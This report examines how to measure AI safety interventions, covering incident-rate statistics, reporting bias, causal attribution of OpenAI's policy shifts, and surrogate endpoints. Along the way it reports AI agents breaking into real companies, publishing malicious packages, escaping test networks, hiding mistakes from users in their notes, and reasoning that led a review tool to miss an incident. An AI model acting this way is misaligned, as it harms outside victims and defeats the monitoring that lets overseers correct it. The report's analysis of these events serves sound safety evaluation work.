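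Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents that occurred during capture-the-flag exercises, in which models have to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

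Applying the rule of three to those runs before the search would have put the rate below 2.1 per 100,000. But six runs had gone wrong, a rate of 4.3 per 100,000, about twice that limit.

With three known incidents in 141,006 runs, an evaluator can estimate the rate directly, at 2.1 per 100,000 runs. The usual tool for finding the range around that estimate is the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of seeing each possible number of rare, independent events when the expected number is known. Three or more incidents would occur only 2.5 percent of the time if the expected number were 0.62, and three or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time if it were 8.77. Those two values are the ends of the 95 percent interval. Dividing them by the number of runs gives a range of roughly 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000, with the top 14 times the bottom.

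Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation assumes the runs were independent, and they were not. Four of the six bad runs attacked the same company, and all three incidents depended on the same kind of configuration mistake at the same partner. If the environments had been properly sealed, there would probably have been no incidents, and a slightly different mistake might have produced dozens.

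It also assumes, wrongly, that the search found everything. Anthropic later reported that its staff were assembling records for METR in August when they came across runs with internet access that the search had missed, including a fourth incident from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the flagged records and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

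Four incidents in 481 million records is less than one per 100 million, about 2,500 times lower than the July figure. The rate was lower because the larger set included training records and many tests unrelated to hacking, where a break-in was much less likely, not because the models had become safer. A rate is not very informative unless the exposure (the amount of activity in which an incident could have occurred) covers comparable activity. Here the most informative exposure would be the number of hacking tests that ran in the partner's environments with the connection open.

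### How many incidents a comparison needs

An evaluator has to compare incident rates with and without an intervention to judge whether it worked, and this takes more incidents than most people expect. Suppose a company has 12 incidents in the year before it installs a new safeguard and six in the year after, with equal exposure. If the safeguard did nothing, each of the 18 incidents was equally likely to fall in either year. The chance of six or fewer falling in the second year is then the same as the chance of six or fewer heads in 18 coin tosses, about 0.12. If a funder backed eight such projects and none had any effect, about one could be expected to show a result at least this good by chance.

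The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about one half, almost regardless of the count's size, so the difference between two such square roots has a standard deviation of about 0.71. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change with the usual two-sided 5 percent test, the expected difference must be about 2.8 standard deviations, or 2.0. Detecting a halving therefore takes about 46 expected incidents before the change and 23 after it, since their square roots are 6.8 and 4.8.

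At Anthropic's July rate, it would take about 2.2 million runs to observe 46 incidents, and the evaluator would need another 2.2 million after the change. A shorter period with no incidents wouldn't be conclusive. If the next 141,006 runs had none, the count would fall from three to zero, but even if the change had no effect, three incidents would all fall in the first of two equal periods one time in eight. An engineer would learn more in an afternoon by checking that the test machines can no longer reach the internet.

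### When success raises the count

The calculations so far assume that detection stays the same, but many safety interventions are meant to improve it. The number of reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that are detected and reported. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new law cuts true incidents from 100 a year to 50 and raises the share reported from 20 percent to 60 percent. The published count would rise by half, from 20 to 30, even though the true number had halved.

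OpenAI may soon produce a rise of this kind. On 16 September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of models behaving in unexpected or concerning ways. Any employee can now flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* lists targets of six business days for simple cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. The company had often waited to collect several cases into one report, and it admits, in a passage quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, that its disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". If the policy works, OpenAI will publish more reports in 2027 than in 2026, even if its models behave the same way in both years.

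The reports are also a poor sample of what happened. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), OpenAI will give priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. This is a sensible way to choose what other researchers should read, but a common, familiar fault may generate fewer reports than a rare, surprising one. A single report may also cover many events. One of the first six describes many instances of GPT-5.6 Sol adding instructions to their working notes to hide mistakes from users.

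CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* relays OpenAI's warnings that the six reports are not comprehensive and do not indicate how often such behaviour occurs. It also describes an earlier case in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI knew about this but did not disclose it, partly because the behaviour resembled something it had already reported. The Hugging Face breach would have gone into the category for complex investigations, which has no fixed timetable, so the most serious incidents could be the last to appear in the record.

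California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests how large the gap between known and published cases may be. The state alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control by mid-November but had told investigators of more than 80, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If both figures are right, OpenAI had published at most about a third of the cases it knew of, and could triple its published total without any new incidents.

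CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes the attorney general calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to IBTimes UK, the 80 are cases in which OpenAI reported losing control of its agents, and they are not separately confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI's 80 and Anthropic's four can't be used to compare how careless the companies are, because Anthropic's figure covers only unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A fair comparison would need to use the same definition for both companies and account for how much testing each did.

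Public incident databases have the same problems and depend more on publicity. Stanford University's AI Index reported that the AI Incident Database had 233 incidents for 2024, up 56 percent from 2023. People also used AI far more in 2024, and journalists wrote about it more, so the rise is weak evidence that an hour of use had become more dangerous.

It is also difficult to decide what counts as one incident. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards with a summary written by AI, is dated 1 September but covers break-ins at three organisations between April and July. Counting entries by month would record one event in September. Before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July, a database built on public reports could not have included any of the break-ins, because even the victims Anthropic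 reached had not known about them.

### Did the PHP patch avert a disaster?

The best recent candidate for an averted disaster involves PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. In August 2026 researchers at the security company Calif, with help from an AI model, found two flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* explains that PHP's developers had planned a coordinated repair, but the details leaked two days early, so they rushed out the patch on 21 October.

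That day, Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported the security researcher Kevin Beaumont's prediction of "a mass of incidents". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider taking offline any system they could not fix right away. Three weeks later, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. The worst campaign described in *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, a review by the security company Hacktron, took control of 24 firewalls in four countries.

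The difference between the forecast and the outcome doesn't show that the patch worked, because the forecast may have been wrong. Some experts told ITPro that people had overestimated the threat. An evaluator would need more information to give the patch a share of the credit.

| What the evaluator would need to know | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| How many servers had the patch before an attacker reached them | Uncertain. Version numbers were unreliable, and outside scans gave misleading answers in both directions |
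| How many attacks would have failed anyway | Probably many. Attackers have to adapt the method to each target |
| What other defences stopped | Cloudflare filtered known forms of the attack for all its customers, and some organisations took their sites offline |
| Whether attackers would have found the flaws by themselves | Unclear. Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the patch, and doesn't know how the attacker got the details |
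| How many break-ins nobody has noticed | Unknown |
| How much harm each prevented break-in would have done | Unknown, and it varies greatly between servers |

The unpatched servers provide a rough comparison. The internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 34.4 million vulnerable PHP installations on 23 October, according to the Czech news site Root.cz (*Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*). If attackers broke into a few dozen of those over the next three weeks, the rate was about one in a million. At that rate, tens of millions of patches would have prevented only dozens of break-ins in that time, assuming the patched servers would otherwise have stayed vulnerable and faced the same risk.

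That estimate could easily be far too low. Victims may not have noticed break-ins, or may have kept quiet about them. The owners of the most valuable servers, which attackers would have put more effort into, probably patched first. The number of vulnerable machines also fell as people installed the patch. Still, if attackers had been about to exploit the flaw on a mass scale, some attacks should have shown up on the millions of machines still exposed. The patch may do most of its good later. Hacktron found that frontier models could adapt the attack to a new target in hours, while the open models it tested could not, and it expects that gap to narrow.

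The answer also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If nobody had found the flaws, there would have been no leak and no patch for attackers to study, and most of October's attempts would probably not have happened. If criminals had found them first, they might have caused a disaster. Researchers at the security company Wiz told Help Net Security that frontier AI models had substantially lowered the barrier to exploiting the flaws. The realistic possibility that criminals would have found them first is the best argument for crediting the people who found and fixed them.

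### What can be observed instead

Because serious incidents are so rare, evaluators often do better to measure something more frequent. One option is the near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. During AISI's July tests, for example, an agent submitted malicious code and a stranger rejected it. Companies can also provoke near misses in simulation. Anthropic rebuilt the exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had published the malicious package. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, against about 30 percent for two newer models. Fewer than 20 runs of each model would usually be enough to detect a difference that large, compared with the millions needed to detect a halving of the real incidents.

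That convenience reduces realism. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

Voluntary reports of near misses have the same reporting bias as reports of incidents, so it is better to count near misses from complete records. Decoy servers provide such records for attacks from outside. The first confirmed successful use of the PHP flaws was against decoys belonging to the researcher Adel Karimi, according to Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí*. The owner of decoys knows how many there are and can record everything that reaches them, so the measured attack rate doesn't depend on victims coming forward.

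Another possible measure is the time it takes to detect an incident. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and the earliest of the other three for about three months. These delays are a clear sign of weak monitoring, but an average delay can mislead because it leaves out incidents that nobody finds and rises when someone finds an old one. Anthropic's average got worse in August because the company had searched more thoroughly.

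A company can avoid this problem by replaying known incidents to see whether its monitors catch them and to estimate the share they detect. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. But one of its new tools for reviewing records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the tool to treat the environment as simulated.

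Detecting an incident is also different from stopping it. According to California's complaint, when an agent escaped its test environment on 20 September, OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. An evaluator who recorded only the time to detection would have rated the company very highly despite that delay.

Repair times are the easiest of these measures to collect in quantity. In February 2026 the UK government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession* described a service that scans 6,000 public bodies for security weaknesses and tells them how to fix what it finds. The median time to fix weaknesses in the domain name system, the internet's address book, had fallen from 50 days to eight. The median for other weaknesses had fallen from 53 days to 32, a much smaller improvement that is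 not in the headline. The service deals with around 400 confirmed weaknesses a month, so changes of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

The press release also claims that a weakness could previously "go unnoticed for nearly 2 months", but according to its notes, the time is counted from when the service alerts an organisation. The figures therefore measure repair, not detection. A weakness that had existed for a year before the alert would still count as an eight-day repair if it was fixed eight days after the alert. The median also doesn't show how long the slowest repairs took, and an attacker may need only one unfixed server.

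The harm prevented by faster repair depends on when attackers arrive. If they are equally likely to come on any day, cutting repair time from 50 days to eight removes 84 percent of their opportunities after the alert. In the PHP case, Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the patch was released, and widespread attempts began within hours of the release. An organisation that took eight days to install the patch would still have been vulnerable on 22 October, by which time there had been millions of attempts.

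## How can a change be attributed to one intervention?

When a measure such as repair time clearly improves, an evaluator still has to work out why. The standard method is to compare people or organisations that received an intervention with similar ones that did not. With thousands of clinics or schools, other influences roughly cancel out. But there are only a few frontier developers, and a law such as SB 53 applies to all the large ones at once. They also watch each other closely, so pressure on one may change what the others do.

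Comparing one company before and after an intervention doesn't work well either, because too much happens at the same time. Between mid-July and late September 2026, OpenAI discovered that its models had broken into Hugging Face, decided that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking, answered questions from Congress and prepared to go public. It also asked for stricter laws and paused training twice. Anyone who had campaigned that summer for OpenAI to do either of these things could claim success, even though the other events may have caused the changes.

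### Contribution analysis

John Mayne, a former official in Canada's Office of the Auditor General, described a method for such cases in ILAC's *Contribution Analysis*, a short guide published in 2008. Mayne thought it was often impossible to say how much of a result a project caused. He suggested asking whether it is reasonable to conclude that the project made a difference, and listed four things an evaluator should establish:

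- The project had a plausible theory of how it would work.
- Its staff did what they planned.
- The expected steps in the results chain occurred.
- Other influences either mattered little or received their share of the credit.

The work takes six steps. The evaluator states the causal question, writes out the theory with its assumptions and risks, and gathers the existing evidence. She then assembles the story and looks for weak links, collects new evidence about those links, and revises the story. In the first step, Mayne advises reconsidering whether to investigate further if the project was too small to have plausibly made an important contribution.

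How far an evaluator must follow the results chain depends on what people already know. In a vaccination programme, she can confirm that patients received the vaccine and rely on earlier research to show that it works. AI safety has little research of that kind. Nobody has shown, for example, that publishing a safety framework lowers risk as reliably as a vaccine produces immunity. So the evaluator should at least check Mayne's next level, which is whether the people the project dealt with directly changed their behaviour, and whether the project helped cause the change.

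In a later brief, *Making causal claims*, Mayne calls an intervention a contributory cause if it was a necessary part of a package of causes that together were enough to produce the change. A bill might pass because campaigners supplied a workable text, a senator wanted to take up the issue and an accident got the public's attention. If the bill needed all three, each made a difference, but none caused it to pass by itself.

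The weakness of contribution analysis is that a sympathetic evaluator can make a reasonable case that almost any project contributed to a change. Mayne tells evaluators to look for other explanations but gives no rule for how much a particular document or interview should change their minds.

### Process tracing and a worked example

Process tracing is better at this. Political scientists use it to explain single events by asking what evidence they would expect to find if each rival explanation were true. They distinguish four kinds of test, shown here for the claim that a bill would not have included a certain clause without a campaign.

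| Test | Example | If the evidence exists | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Campaigners met the bill's author a month earlier | The claim is slightly more likely | Slightly less likely |
| Hoop | Campaigners proposed the clause before it appeared in a draft | The claim survives | The claim is almost certainly false |
| Smoking gun | The author wrote privately that she added the clause because of the campaign | The claim is very likely true | Little changes, since few authors write such notes |
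| Doubly decisive | A complete drafting record shows that only the campaign changed her mind | The claim is true and its rivals are false | The claim is false |

Doubly decisive evidence is rare. Bennett, a political scientist, explains in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* that the tests draw informally on Bayesian logic. Under this logic, evidence supports a claim to the extent that the evidence is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false.

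In an invented example, an evaluator starts with a 30 percent probability that the campaign was necessary for the clause. She then finds that the bill copies the campaign's wording. She thinks this had a 60 percent chance of happening if the campaign was necessary and a 10 percent chance if it was not. On these numbers, the campaign would be necessary in 30 of 100 cases, and the bill would copy its wording in 18 of those. The bill would also copy the wording in 7 of the other 70 cases. The probability that the campaign was necessary is therefore 18 out of 25, or 72 percent.

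Legislative staff then tell her that they would have included the clause anyway. Staff like to take credit for their own bills, so she thinks there was a 0.2 chance of hearing this even if the campaign had been necessary, and a 0.6 chance if it had not. That leaves 3.6 of the 18 bills where the campaign was necessary and 4.2 of the seven where it was not, so the probability that it was necessary falls to 46 percent.

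The answer depends heavily on the 0.1 chance that someone who had already decided to include a clause would still copy the campaign's wording. They might do so just to save time. If that chance is 0.4 instead, the copied text raises the probability only from 30 to 39 percent, and the staff's statement then lowers it to 18 percent. The calculation also treats the copied text and the staff's statement as independent evidence. If staff denied the campaign's influence because the copying embarrassed them, their denial should count for less.

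Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt doubt that a formal method can settle such questions. In a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they call evaluating advocacy a craft that depends on trained judgment. They compare the American campaigns for health care reform and for limits on carbon emissions, which both spent years building coalitions and courting business. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the carbon bill never reached the Senate floor, and they suggest that the difference may have been mainly luck. Their ideal evaluator is like an intelligence analyst who knows the people involved and learns even from their lies. Such a person would also be much better than an outsider at choosing between estimates of 0.1 and 0.4.

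### Why did OpenAI ask for a stronger law?

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to request changes to SB 53, which the company had once fought.

An evaluator would first have to establish how much OpenAI's position had changed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Engadget dates OpenAI's opposition to 2024, before SB 53 existed, perhaps confusing the bill with SB 1047. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* calls the shift a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom in August 2025 did not name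 the bill.

In that letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and already had an arrangement with the federal testing centre. The proposal would have required little more of OpenAI, so the later request for additional duties was a real change.

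OpenAI may have warmed to state laws because it wants a single national standard. On 15 July 2026, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* praised the California, New York and Illinois laws as steps towards one. OpenAI discovered the breach four days later, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’*, so the breach probably doesn't explain the company's change in attitude.

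But in the same post, Lehane warned against "policy creep" and said that states should not conduct highly technical reviews. Five weeks later, OpenAI asked California alone to add a technical duty. A preference for uniform state laws does not explain that request, because the duty would have made the laws less alike.

The breach explains it much better. The timing fits, and OpenAI wanted developers to watch for models that might get past another organisation's defences and expose its private data, which closely matches what its own models had done to Hugging Face.

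There is less evidence that advocacy caused the change. According to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026), more than 1,000 tech employees petitioned the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. In August, 31 members of Congress asked OpenAI for logs and for its plans to prevent a repeat. Neither group appears to have asked for the amendment that OpenAI proposed, and both were reacting to incidents of this kind, so any effect their pressure had on the company was partly an effect of the breach. To claim more credit, an advocacy group would need evidence such as an earlier proposal with the same wording. The people who campaigned for SB 53 have a better claim to have contributed, since without them OpenAI might have had no California law to amend.

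Legal exposure is a possible explanation, but it is hard to test. SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the breach, so OpenAI was not trying to soften a penalty under that law. It may have expected trouble under other laws and wanted to look cooperative. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI refused to give Congress the logs, which could reflect worry about lawsuits or a wish to protect sensitive security details. Knowing when OpenAI first received subpoenas and legal advice would help test this explanation.

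OpenAI also had commercial reasons to ask for the amendment. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) notes that OpenAI was preparing a stock market listing, and support for regulation might reassure investors. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, although he thought the safeguards might be necessary anyway. OpenAI had announced similar monitoring of its own three days before the request, so complying with the amendment would have cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from scratch. In September OpenAI proposed limiting federal frontier rules to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, so the amendment is unlikely to have been aimed at start-ups, though it could have been aimed at larger rivals.

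OpenAI gave another reason that month, when it endorsed four more California bills. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the company had reconsidered some of them because of a recent jump in capabilities. This is only weak evidence of why it changed its position, because a company would be unlikely to credit lobbyists in public. The legislature had already passed all four bills, so the endorsement can't have helped them pass.

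The breach best explains what OpenAI asked California to add. OpenAI's older interest in matching state laws helps explain why it was willing to ask a state at all. The evidence for the other causes is too weak to determine how much any of them contributed.

### What the training pauses add

A company gives up almost nothing by calling for a law, so OpenAI's decisions about its own training are better evidence of what influences its behavior. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown it announced on 18 August both to the breach and to early evidence that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* it had adopted in April 2025, required safeguards during the development of any model at that level.

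The dates help to separate these causes. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on work that could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It did this before deciding on 7 August that Astra might have critical abilities, so the framework's rule was probably not the reason. After 7 August it extended its new monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, which is better evidence that the framework mattered. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models intended for release. It did not date this pause and cited both causes for the slowdown as a whole, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the pause.

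The September pause is easier to explain. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI said, in a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, that its safety case, a written argument that the training was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The company stopped that run, then all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The incident did far less damage than July's, but it contradicted an assumption in the safety case. OpenAI announced the pause in its own report on the incident, so public anger about this escape probably did not cause the pause, although the attention since July may have made the company more cautious.

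The two incidents also led to different repairs. After July, OpenAI reduced its training systems' connections to the internet but kept some for purposes such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's own attacking agents later found weaknesses in almost all of the remaining connections. When OpenAI resumed training after the September pause, it cut off internet access altogether. Its general concern about safety had produced only a partial repair before the second failure.

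A breach does not always lead to a pause. Anthropic had disclosed its own break-ins in late July, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require a pause. OpenAI also had Astra to worry about and was under more public scrutiny. The two companies differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference mattered.

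### Would developers have done it anyway?

Sceptics can argue that OpenAI would have taken most of these steps without any campaign or law. A company whose agents escape has to worry about customers, lawsuits and its own secrets. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports that Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, told reporters that everything the company was doing aimed to prevent another Hugging Face incident. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treated shelving GPT-6.1 Astra as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

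This argument is persuasive about the summer of 2026. A campaign that began in August to get OpenAI to contain its models better would probably have changed little. But OpenAI had many of the same incentives in June, when its containment was inadequate. Self-interest better explains why companies fix a fault after an embarrassing failure than why they would find it beforehand.

The answer also depends on how far back the sceptic imagines removing outside influence. Without the campaigns of August 2026, OpenAI would still have had its framework to apply to Astra. But it might have written a weaker framework, or none, if there had been no outside pressure since 2023.

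Developers also have stronger selfish reasons to adopt some practices than others. Every developer wants to stop thieves from copying its weights, but it has less reason to tell a victim about a break-in the victim hasn't noticed, or to show its logs to critics. If a company starts doing those things after an intervention, it is harder to believe that it would have done them anyway.

### When the effect is a head start

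Many changes would have happened later without the intervention. A campaign that gets a law passed one year early deserves credit for one year of that law. Suppose the law lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points a year (an invented number). Over ten years the law would lower it by about one percentage point, but the campaign would account for only 0.1 points of that.

The evaluator usually does not know how long the law would have been delayed without the campaign. She might give a 50 percent chance that it would have passed one year later, 20 percent that it would have passed two years later, and 30 percent that it would not have passed within ten years. The campaign's expected effect is then 3.9 extra years of the law (0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 10). Three of those years come from the chance that the law would not have passed within ten years, so that is the probability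 to investigate most carefully.

Some years also matter more than others. The year in which developers first train models that can escape their controls may matter more than the five years before it. But a campaign that hurries may get a weaker law than a later one would have.

OpenAI's controls on Astra may be another example of a head start. OpenAI discovered the breach on 19 July and made its decision about Astra on 7 August. If its framework would have forced the same controls on 7 August anyway, the breach brought them forward by 19 days. The breach had a larger effect on less capable models, because OpenAI's new monitoring also covers training and tests with tools for models below the critical level.

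### When several groups claim the same win

Teles and Schmitt observe that many groups claim to be the decisive force behind any new law. Even if all of them are sincere, the credit they claim can add up to more than 100%.

Suppose a bill has a 20 percent chance of passing with no campaign, 50 percent if either of two groups campaigns alone, and 60 percent if both do. Together, the groups add 40 percentage points. If each group claims the 30 points it would have added alone, their claims total 60. If each claims the 10 points that would be lost without it, their claims total 20, leaving half of the joint effect unclaimed.

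The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit by averaging what each group adds over every order in which the groups could have joined. Here each group adds 30 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so each gets 20, and the shares add up to the full 40. But a funder deciding whether to pay for the second group next time should use 10, because the first group will be working anyway.

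The same problem arises between different kinds of intervention. A funder who supported both responsible scaling policies and AISI's testing could easily count Anthropic's classifiers twice.

### Funders' best grants

Funders also claim credit for the later success of groups they supported early. Manifund, which gives part-time grantmakers money to spend on AI safety, argues that a few successes can prove the value of its programme. Its main example is a $143,000 grant in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research organisation. Timaeus later merged with another group, Resolution, and won $160 million from Coefficient Giving, which Manifund calls that funder's largest AI safety grant. Manifund calculates that if its grant had been a shareholder's stake, the grant would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on all grants of this kind.

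This argument is better than a list of favourites, because if one success is worth more than the whole budget, the programme was worthwhile even if every other grant achieved nothing. But the $7.6 million reflects the confidence that another funder, Coefficient Giving, has in Timaeus, and that funder could be wrong. Also, unlike a bad investment, which can't lose more than its cost, a bad safety project can make the world more dangerous.

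Manifund also gets full credit for its stake in the calculation. If another funder would have started Timaeus on the same terms, the grant added little. Manifund's conclusion holds only if the probability that no other funder would have stepped in was more than about 68 percent ($5.2 million divided by $7.6 million). Manifund does not estimate this probability. It does recognise the problem for Apollo Research, calling its $335,000 less exciting because other funders had already provided $2 million.

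The evidence about the counterfactual is better for a much smaller grant. Manifund paid $7,200 for Rob Long to spend five weeks researching AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million, and called the grant "absolutely clutch". He is well placed to know what he would have done without the grant, though he is not a neutral source.

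Manifund chose its examples after it knew how they had turned out, partly by asking an AI model to rank its past grants. Even a funder with no special judgment would probably have a success to show, since 20 grants that each have a 5 percent chance of spectacular success have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one. Money for AI safety has also grown quickly, so an average group from 2023 might have raised much more by 2026. Manifund publishes a dashboard of all its grants, so an outsider could compare all its grantees with similar groups it did not fund.

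Teles and Schmitt recommend that kind of comparison. They think funders should back many different strategies, expect most to fail and judge the portfolio as a whole. One lucky bill is then less likely to make a funder look brilliant, and funders are no longer tempted to support only projects that are sure to deliver something. To judge the portfolio fairly, a funder would have to include every grant and try to estimate the harm done by the bad ones.

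Their advice is harder to follow over two years, because they want funders to use the longest feasible horizon. A policy can unravel after it passes, as the US tax reform of 1986 gradually did. AI safety grants also tend to succeed or fail together. After the Hugging Face breach, every campaign for outside audits had a better argument than in June. A funder with 20 such campaigns might see many succeed that autumn, but it would learn more about the effect of the breach than about its own judgment.

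## Do early signals predict later safety?

A funder who must decide after two years has to use early signals, such as the adoption of a safety practice, to guess whether AI will be safer years later. Medical researchers have a similar problem, because a trial that waits to see who dies can take too long to be useful. They often rely on an early proxy, called a surrogate. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives the example of high blood pressure. Lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, but earlier research had shown that it reduces heart attacks and strokes. A company testing a new blood pressure drug therefore needed to show only that the drug lowered blood pressure.

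### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what makes a surrogate trustworthy. It has to predict the later outcome, and it has to capture everything the treatment does to that outcome. If researchers already know a patient's surrogate result, finding out whether the patient got the treatment should then tell them nothing more about the outcome. In symbols:

Y ⊥ W | S, X

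Here Y is the later outcome, W is whether someone received the treatment, S is the surrogate, and X is what researchers knew about the person beforehand. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given".

Suppose campaigners press some companies to publish safety frameworks, and a funder uses publication as a surrogate for fewer serious incidents. Prentice's condition holds only if companies that published under pressure are as safe, on average, as similar companies that published without it. This is doubtful, because companies that were pressured may put less effort into following their frameworks.

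*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the condition can fail. First, the treatment may affect the outcome through something other than the surrogate, as when smaller school classes raise later earnings through skills that tests do not measure. Second, something unobserved may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, a cautious chief executive might make a company more likely to publish a framework and less likely to have an accident, even if the framework had no effect.

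*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's condition a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Cancer researchers often require only that a treatment's effect on the surrogate reliably predicts its effect on the final outcome. A surrogate can show which patients are likely to do well without showing which treatments will help them. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, the time patients live without a relapse met this looser requirement as a surrogate for survival in colon cancer treated after surgery. In most advanced solid tumours, tumour shrinkage did not meet it.

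### The surrogate index

One surrogate rarely captures everything, so Athey and colleagues combine several. They start with past data that records both the early results and the later outcome, and use it to estimate the average outcome for people with given early results and backgrounds:

μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

The surrogate index is a prediction of a later outcome based on early signals. Researchers calculate it for everyone in a new study, where the later outcome is still unknown, and compare its average with and without the intervention.

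Suppose past records show that 60 percent of people who find work within a year have a job nine years later, compared with 30 percent of the others, and that a training scheme raises the share who find work within a year from 40 to 50 percent. The average index is 42 percent without the scheme (0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 30) and 45 percent with it, so the estimated long-term effect is three percentage points.

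The estimate is correct if three assumptions hold:

- Among people with the same background, who received the intervention is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. Random assignment ensures this.
- The early results meet Prentice's condition.
- People with the same background and early results have the same prospects in the old data as in the new study.

Researchers cannot tell from the data used in the method whether these assumptions are true. To check the method, Athey and colleagues used a job-training experiment in California that followed people for nine years. They hid the later outcomes in one county, Riverside, and built an index using data from three other places. Their estimates, based on six quarters of data on work, earnings and welfare payments, were close to the true long-term effects.

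Other checks have been less favorable. *Estimating long-term treatment effects* applied the index to nine long-running trials in development economics and found that it underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* reports that medical trials with a surrogate as their main outcome overestimate health benefits by more than 40 percent. Because the direction of the error seems to vary by field, a funder can't apply a standard correction.

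*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared decisions based on the surrogate index with decisions based on two-month results in 200 Netflix experiments. The decisions agreed in about 95 percent of the experiments, but agreement was easier because about 79 percent of the experiments had no significant effect after two months. The index identified 65 percent of the changes that the two-month results would have supported.

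### The missing past data

Building such an index for AI safety would require records of many developers or models, with their early signals and later outcomes. Only 12 companies had published safety frameworks by 2025, and none has caused a catastrophe. If no record contains a catastrophe, the index will be zero for every company, and every safety practice will appear to have no effect. Smaller incidents are more common, but outsiders mainly see the ones that companies choose to publish.

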